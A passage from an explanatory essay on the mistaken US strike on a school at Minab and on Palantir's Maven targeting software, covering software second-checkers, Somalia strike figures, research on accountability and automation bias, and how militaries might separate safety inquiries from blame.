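Palantir says it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg they agree that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but said users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. A reviewer at a console is unlikely to have read the contract, so the screen would need to show which checks the software has not made.

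Former officers who spoke to Albergotti instead blame the human analysts who missed the changes or failed to enter them in the targeting database. In March, officials had likewise told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

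These positions mostly concern different questions. People created the false label and left it uncorrected, well before Maven became central to American targeting. Reliance on Maven may help explain why nobody caught the error in February. No public evidence shows that the software malfunctioned or chose the school on its own.

The reports of ignored alerts and of misplaced reliance on Maven are harder to reconcile. If staff were waiting for a warning that the software was never designed to give, they needed to know its limits. A better warning might not have helped, though, if commanders received one and overrode it. Both may have happened, to different people or in different systems, but the unpublished inquiry is probably the only way to find out.

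It is also uncertain whether a slower process would have spared the school. Staff who spent hours on each file might have opened a recent image, and a headquarters without Maven might have attacked fewer places that day. But the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a top priority, so planners might have chosen the site anyway. No AI was involved in 1999 when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA, working from old maps, had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

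Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades. He also told Albergotti that people might rely too heavily on machine outputs and cut short their own review. A headquarters with few skilled targeting officers has more reason to want Maven's help, even though it has fewer people who can tell when Maven is wrong.

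### Can software be the second checker?

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They check for anything that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies "that human review may have missed", according to a person familiar with the work. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for missed errors or false alarms.

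Whether such a tool is an independent check depends mainly on what it reads:

| Source the tool reads | What it could have found at Minab | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The targeting database | An old entry, but no sign of a school | It repeats whatever error the entry contains |
| Notes in other intelligence systems | The analyst's remarks from 2019 | For many errors, nobody has written a note |
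| Old and new satellite images | New walls, entrances and a playground | A building can change its use without changing its appearance |
| Public maps, websites and business listings | The school's name and website | Listings may be missing, outdated or planted by the enemy |

A tool that reads only the targeting database can catch a typing error or a missing date, but it relies on whatever the database gets wrong about the outside world. It may even make matters worse if a reviewer mistakes "no inconsistencies found" for a fresh look at the building. Some targeting experts want software to compare the database automatically with services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. That would have been a more useful check at Minab, because the information would have come from outside the military's records.

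Like a human checker, the tool should assess the evidence before it receives the label. A model that reviews a target it proposed may misread the same image twice, and a high confidence score would not rule this out. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, because its developers had given it the wrong training data. Today's models are much more capable, but wrong or missing data can still cause errors.

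A good tool could give people much more time for doubtful targets. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the tool flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 58 targets, eight of them wrong. The 20 reviewers, on 12-hour shifts, would have more than four hours for each flagged target if they looked at nothing else. But then no one would check the two wrong targets that the tool missed. Reviewers could reduce this risk by also examining a random sample of the unflagged targets.

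The results are much worse if the tool shares the database's errors. If it flagged only 10% of the wrong targets, with the same rate of false alarms, reviewers would find one real error in about 50 alerts and would soon learn to dismiss them.

Somebody also has to act on an alert. After Minab, a commander who is alerted to old data could still bypass the warning to save time, unless the system holds the target until a named person explains why the strike should go ahead. A red team could review the hardest cases.

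Centcom could test the new functions before relying on them. It could plant known errors in a practice list, such as bases that have since become schools or clinics, and count the errors found by the software alone, by people alone, and by both working together. The last figure matters most, because a tool that catches only the errors people would have caught anyway adds little.

### Maven in Somalia

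A single strike can't show whether Maven makes mistaken attacks more or less common. Namir Shabibi of Airwars looked for a pattern in an earlier campaign. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published jointly with The Intercept, compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

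| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Each strike also killed about 1.3 times as many civilians on average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14% to just over 20%, but the first period had so few strikes that this rise could easily be due to chance.

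Other changes could explain the rise. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes would probably have increased both strikes and civilian deaths even without AI.

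The counts are uncertain. Airwars depends on local reports, and its *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, but in February 2024 a Centcom official said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria, where US forces had struck more than 85 targets. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes.

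Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures for Somalia.

Shabibi also describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. The Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

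If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still needed to know who was in it. When software finds more vehicles, people have to work out who is in each one, often with no more time or evidence than before.

The Pentagon could study Maven's effect much better than Airwars can, because it knows which strikes used the system. It could compare those strikes with similar ones made without it under the same rules of engagement. It would also need to count the proposed targets that reviewers rejected, since a low rate of mistaken strikes could mean either that the software rarely proposes wrong targets or that reviewers are catching them.

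## Does holding people to account make them check more carefully?

Accountability can make people check more carefully, but the evidence is limited, and the effect seems to depend on what they have to answer for. It also helps only if checking would reveal the error. Armed forces have rarely punished anyone publicly after the mistaken attacks in the previous sections, and it is unclear whether more punishment would have made later crews more careful or just less willing to report mistakes.

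### Pilots and students

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional airline pilots in a simulator with automated aids that sometimes failed. They told one group that they would monitor the pilots' use of the automation and ask them to justify it in an interview. They told the other group that the data-collection computer had broken down, then switched off the monitors and turned the video camera away. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

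After the flight, the pilots filled in a questionnaire. Those who said they had felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to have double-checked it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

This doesn't show that feeling accountable makes pilots check, because the researchers could not assign the feeling at random. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Suppose half of all pilots are conscientious and miss 10% of errors, while the rest miss 40%. If 80% of the conscientious pilots feel accountable but only 20% of the others do, pilots who feel accountable will miss 16% of errors and those who don't will miss 34%, even if feeling accountable has no effect on how they check.

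Another problem is that pilots who knew they had checked well may have been more willing to call themselves accountable afterwards. Their memories were also unreliable, since some remembered seeing cues that had not been there. Mosier and colleagues found the pattern in an analysis after the experiment, which makes a chance result more likely.

The lack of a difference between the two groups is also weak evidence, because airline pilots are accountable for their flying throughout their careers, and a camera pointing at the wall may not have made them feel any less responsible.

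In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for accuracy, some for overall performance, some for speed, and others for nothing in particular. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked the automated aid more often and made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed did not have these effects. The extra checking did not noticeably slow the students' responses.

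Another experiment with a similar flying task suggests why accountability could help there. Skitka reports that when an automated aid failed to announce six events, students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The events were easy to see, so students with the aid missed them mainly because they weren't looking, which a person who expects to answer for mistakes can correct. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did query its transponder but got no reply, and greater accountability would not have changed that.

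### Answering for the result or for the method

Psychologists distinguish between outcome accountability, where people answer only for the result, and process accountability, where they have to justify how they decided, whatever the result.

The distinction may partly explain why the pilots and students differed. The students who improved knew which result counted. The pilots expected to justify their strategies, which people can often do by describing standard practice. But the pilots also expected their performance to be evaluated, so they faced both kinds of accountability. The difference in experience between pilots and students is at least as good an explanation.

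*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments comparing process accountability with outcome accountability and found no significant difference overall. Process accountability worked better in simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and outcome accountability worked better in complex ones, by 0.48. These figures are uncertain because only three experiments used simple tasks and the results varied widely within both groups of experiments. The listed sample sizes also add up to 1,362 people, not the stated 1,080, apparently because one experiment's numbers appear twice.

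*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) likewise found that process accountability improved judgment in simple tasks but not in complex ones. By contrast, van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, reports that managers made better decisions when the focus was on process.

The task in the largest experiment was closer to intelligence work than to piloting. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others, and those who answered for results did better than those who answered for their method. The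 gap grew over time.

However, people who had to justify their method wrote explanations that helped other forecasters more. A weapons crew also needs such explanations, since one member's accurate judgment is of little use if the person who fires never hears the reasons for it. Combining process and outcome accountability gave better accuracy than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

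The forecasters could learn from results because they had up to 137 questions to answer. Weapons crews rarely get such feedback. Suppose one crew wrongly fires at 1% of the friendly aircraft it finds hard to identify, and another at 0.1%. After ten such encounters, about 90% of crews like the first will have made no such mistake, compared with 99% of crews like the second, so a commander who judges by results alone could hardly tell them apart. Outcome accountability therefore suits simulators, where instructors can plant many errors. In service, a commander will mostly have to ask how the crew checked.

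People held to account are more likely to look for weaknesses in their own reasoning when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. When they do know, they tend to adopt that view. A crew that answers only to a commander who clearly wants to fire may therefore become less critical. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on the forecasting study, told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

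### What followed six cases

Accountability in combat also depends on what crews expect to happen after a mistake. The table treats the two Patriot shootdowns separately because their inquiries had different results:

| Case | Whose conduct the inquiry examined | What became public | Known discipline | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain, his crew and officers up to a rear admiral | A report with deletions, within seven weeks | None; the defense secretary withdrew one letter of censure | No individual, officially |
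| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot crew; the British board also examined the aircraft and procedures | A British summary and a US news release | None | No individual |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Two batteries and their command post | A summary, after more than 20 months | None announced | Patriot units, which lost their freedom to fire |
| Kunduz, 2015 | The aircrew, ground force and headquarters | A redacted report of more than 3,000 pages | 16 people, with measures including reprimands and removal from command; no criminal charges | Operators and commanders |
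| Kabul, 2021 | The strike team and its commanders | A summary, then redacted documents after a newspaper sued | None | No individual |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain, his watch team and the strike group's staff | A heavily redacted report, after a year | Unspecified "accountability actions" | Not public |
| Minab, 2026 | Service members involved in the strike | No official report by late November 2026 | None announced | No individual, as far as is known |

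None of these inquiries led to a publicly known penalty for a manufacturer or for the people who designed the training. A few led to changes in equipment or courses, which were consequences for the organisations involved but not for individuals in them.

The Los Angeles Times' *1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster* reports that a Navy board considered action against officers as senior as Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the Gulf task force, but rejected it. Only Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who coordinated the ship's air defences, received a letter of censure. The letter was meant to instruct him privately and stay off his record. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral Crowe argued that publicity had made private instruction impossible and that Lustig was not culpable.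 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed and withdrew the letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the decision to take no action surprised many naval officers.

Other captains who compared the case with that of USS Stark a year earlier may have concluded that it was safer for their careers to shoot. Stark's captain had failed to fire at an attacker, and 37 sailors died. The Navy reprimanded him and his tactical action officer, and both left the service. Captain Rogers kept his command after firing at an airliner and killing 290 people, and he later received a medal for his service. The circumstances of the two cases differed greatly, however.

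Nobody faced charges or discipline over the Tornado, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*. It is less clear whether anyone did over the F/A-18. The head of Central Command asked for a review of the findings, but his spokeswoman did not know its outcome, according to a Washington Post story copied in the AI Incident Database. Other crews could learn little from the published summary because, as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* points out, it did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft.

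Kunduz is the only case in which the military disciplined people at several levels. It concluded that some people had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that this wasn't a war crime because they had not meant to attack a hospital. After the Kabul strike, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

Individual punishment seems more likely when someone has disobeyed a clear order than when a crew has misread the evidence. In 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian troops training in Afghanistan, killing four. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* reports that he had disobeyed an instruction to hold fire, and that a general thought he had used self-defence as a pretext. He is no longer allowed to fly Air Force aircraft. It is much harder to punish an operator who obeys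 every order but never opens the page of track data.

### Did the Gettysburg's captain lose his job?

Captain Hodges handed over command on January 30, 2025, less than six weeks after his ship shot down the jet. The Washington Times says he was "relieved of duty after a standard two-year tour". In the Navy, the incoming captain always "relieves" the outgoing one, so the word does not necessarily mean he was dismissed. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that he finished his tour, though it calls the handover at sea uncommon. Baird Maritime's *Captain of US Navy ship involved in "friendly fire" shootdown relinquishes command* says he took command in February 2023, which also fits a normal two-year tour.

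When the Navy dismisses a captain, it usually says that it has lost confidence in him or her. The U.S. Pacific Fleet used that phrase about the captain of USS Fitzgerald after a collision in 2017 killed seven sailors. U.S. Fleet Forces Command used it about the captain of the carrier Truman after the ship hit a merchant vessel in February 2025, injuring no one. The phrase isn't used about Hodges in the same press release, so his departure was probably routine, although he may have been reprimanded privately.

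After the shootdown, the Truman's aircrew would be flying past the same cruiser again. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators traced unauthorised disclosures about the shootdown to aircrew who were upset that nobody was acting to prevent another one and that there seemed to be little accountability.

### The case for personal responsibility

Supporters of personal responsibility argue that a human check means little unless somebody has to answer for it. The monitoring experiments, in which people who expected individual feedback loafed less, support this view. A system could require reviewers to record which image they examined and its date, so that an investigator could later tell whether they had checked it or only signed off.

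Under the UN guiding principles of 2019, humans must remain responsible for the use of weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

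That doctrine covers fewer mistaken attacks than its name suggests. It normally requires a crime by a subordinate, and an honest misidentification usually isn't one. If an analyst, a lawyer and an operator each make a small, innocent mistake, there may be no crime for their commander to answer for, even if he or she organised their work badly.

Minab may test this limit. The UN mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says the mission's report isn't binding but could support later cases in international courts. The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court, so a trial at that court would face serious obstacles.

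Armed forces can hold commanders to a broader standard than criminal law does. A Navy captain is responsible for a collision even if someone else was steering. Under the same principle, a commander would be responsible for sending out a crew that had never practised with its carrier, or for bypassing alerts about old intelligence. Holding commanders responsible could prevent more errors than punishing operators, because commanders control staffing, training and the pace of operations.

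### The moral crumple zone

Critics reply that blame tends to fall on the nearest human. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system's reputation and its makers. She developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators only partly controlled or understood complex automation.

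A military example comes from 1994, when two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Investigators found failures in several organisations, but only Captain Jim Wang, who had led a control team aboard a radar aircraft, faced a court-martial, which acquitted him.

The cases in the table fit Elish's idea less well. In most of them, the military publicly punished no one, and after Vincennes it put most of the blame on Iran. Operators mostly shared in the military's protection rather than absorbing the consequences. Her argument is more persuasive about who escapes scrutiny. An inquiry limited to whether a crew acted reasonably can clear the crew without examining who gave them an unreliable system and too little training.

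Lawsuits rarely fill this gap. The AI Incident Database lists a Reuters story about a woman who sued Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, over a friendly-fire death in Iraq. But under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, a contractor can generally escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that only it knew about.

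One way to reconcile the two sides is to ask who had the information, time and authority to prevent the error. The crew that fired on the Tornado could do little about a silent transponder and missing communications equipment, but those who sent the battery to war without that equipment could have kept the battery out of action until the equipment arrived. The battle watch captain in Gettysburg's strike group had the authority to order a halt. At Minab, responsibility might fall on whoever bypassed the alerts rather than on the crew that launched the missiles, since the crew mostly needed coordinates to launch.

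Fear of punishment can also discourage crews from reporting faults before an accident happens. Suppose a fault appears five times without causing harm before it kills someone. If crews have a 50% chance of reporting each occurrence, the chance of at least one report before the death is about 97%. If fear lowers the reporting rate to 10%, that chance falls to 41%. Somebody would still have to act on the report, and warnings before the Patriot shootdowns went unheeded.

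### How aviation separates learning from punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to warn TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the reports went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA staff read each report, may call the reporter for details, then remove identifying information and publish warnings about hazards.

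A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it in some other way. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must meet other conditions, such as having no recent violations. This protection gives pilots an incentive to report near misses, but it doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities.

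NASA has received more than two million reports, so people do use the system, but that total doesn't measure how many accidents the reports have prevented. The reports also can't measure how common an error is, because pilots choose what to report.

### Could a military do the same after killing civilians?

For near misses, armed forces could copy the system fairly closely, and parts of the US military already run similar programmes for aircrews. A Patriot operator could report a false missile track, a sailor could report an IFF display that shows old replies, and an analyst could report that a site labelled as a base has a playground. An office outside the chain of command would have to receive the reports, since few people will admit mistakes to the officer who writes their evaluation. It would also need staff with security clearances, because many of the details would be secret.

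When civilians have died, air crash investigations are a better model than NASA's system, which excludes accidents. Many countries hold one inquiry into the causes of a crash and a separate one into blame. The US armed forces already do something similar after many aircraft accidents. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them, while a legal inquiry has to gather its own evidence.

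A promise like that must not amount to immunity for war crimes, which states have a duty to investigate. It could be limited to what a witness tells the safety inquiry. Prosecutors could still use radio recordings, computer logs and messages, and could interview the witness separately under normal legal protections. They might lose some cases in which only a confession would have proved recklessness. Automatically logging each alert and the name of anyone who overrides it would make such cases rarer.

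Minab shows what can happen without a clear separation. In March 2026 Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), the command received the findings in April but let only a handful of officers see what witnesses had said. Some of that information could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

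Intelligence analysts would normally also have reviewed all the relevant images and other evidence, but by early July no one had ordered this. One of Cohen's sources said that the review and the investigation could have run at once, while a US official said that the investigation was meant to replace the review. The official attributed the delay to long-standing failures across several layers of the organisation. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that in July members of Congress called for the findings to be published.

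A safety inquiry could keep the analyst's name and statement confidential but still publish the age of the images, the system's alerts and the checks that nobody made. Families would learn how their relatives died, though not always who was responsible. Some would reasonably find that insufficient, but others may care more about the explanation. Nathan White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Washington Post that he did not want anyone punished for his son's death.
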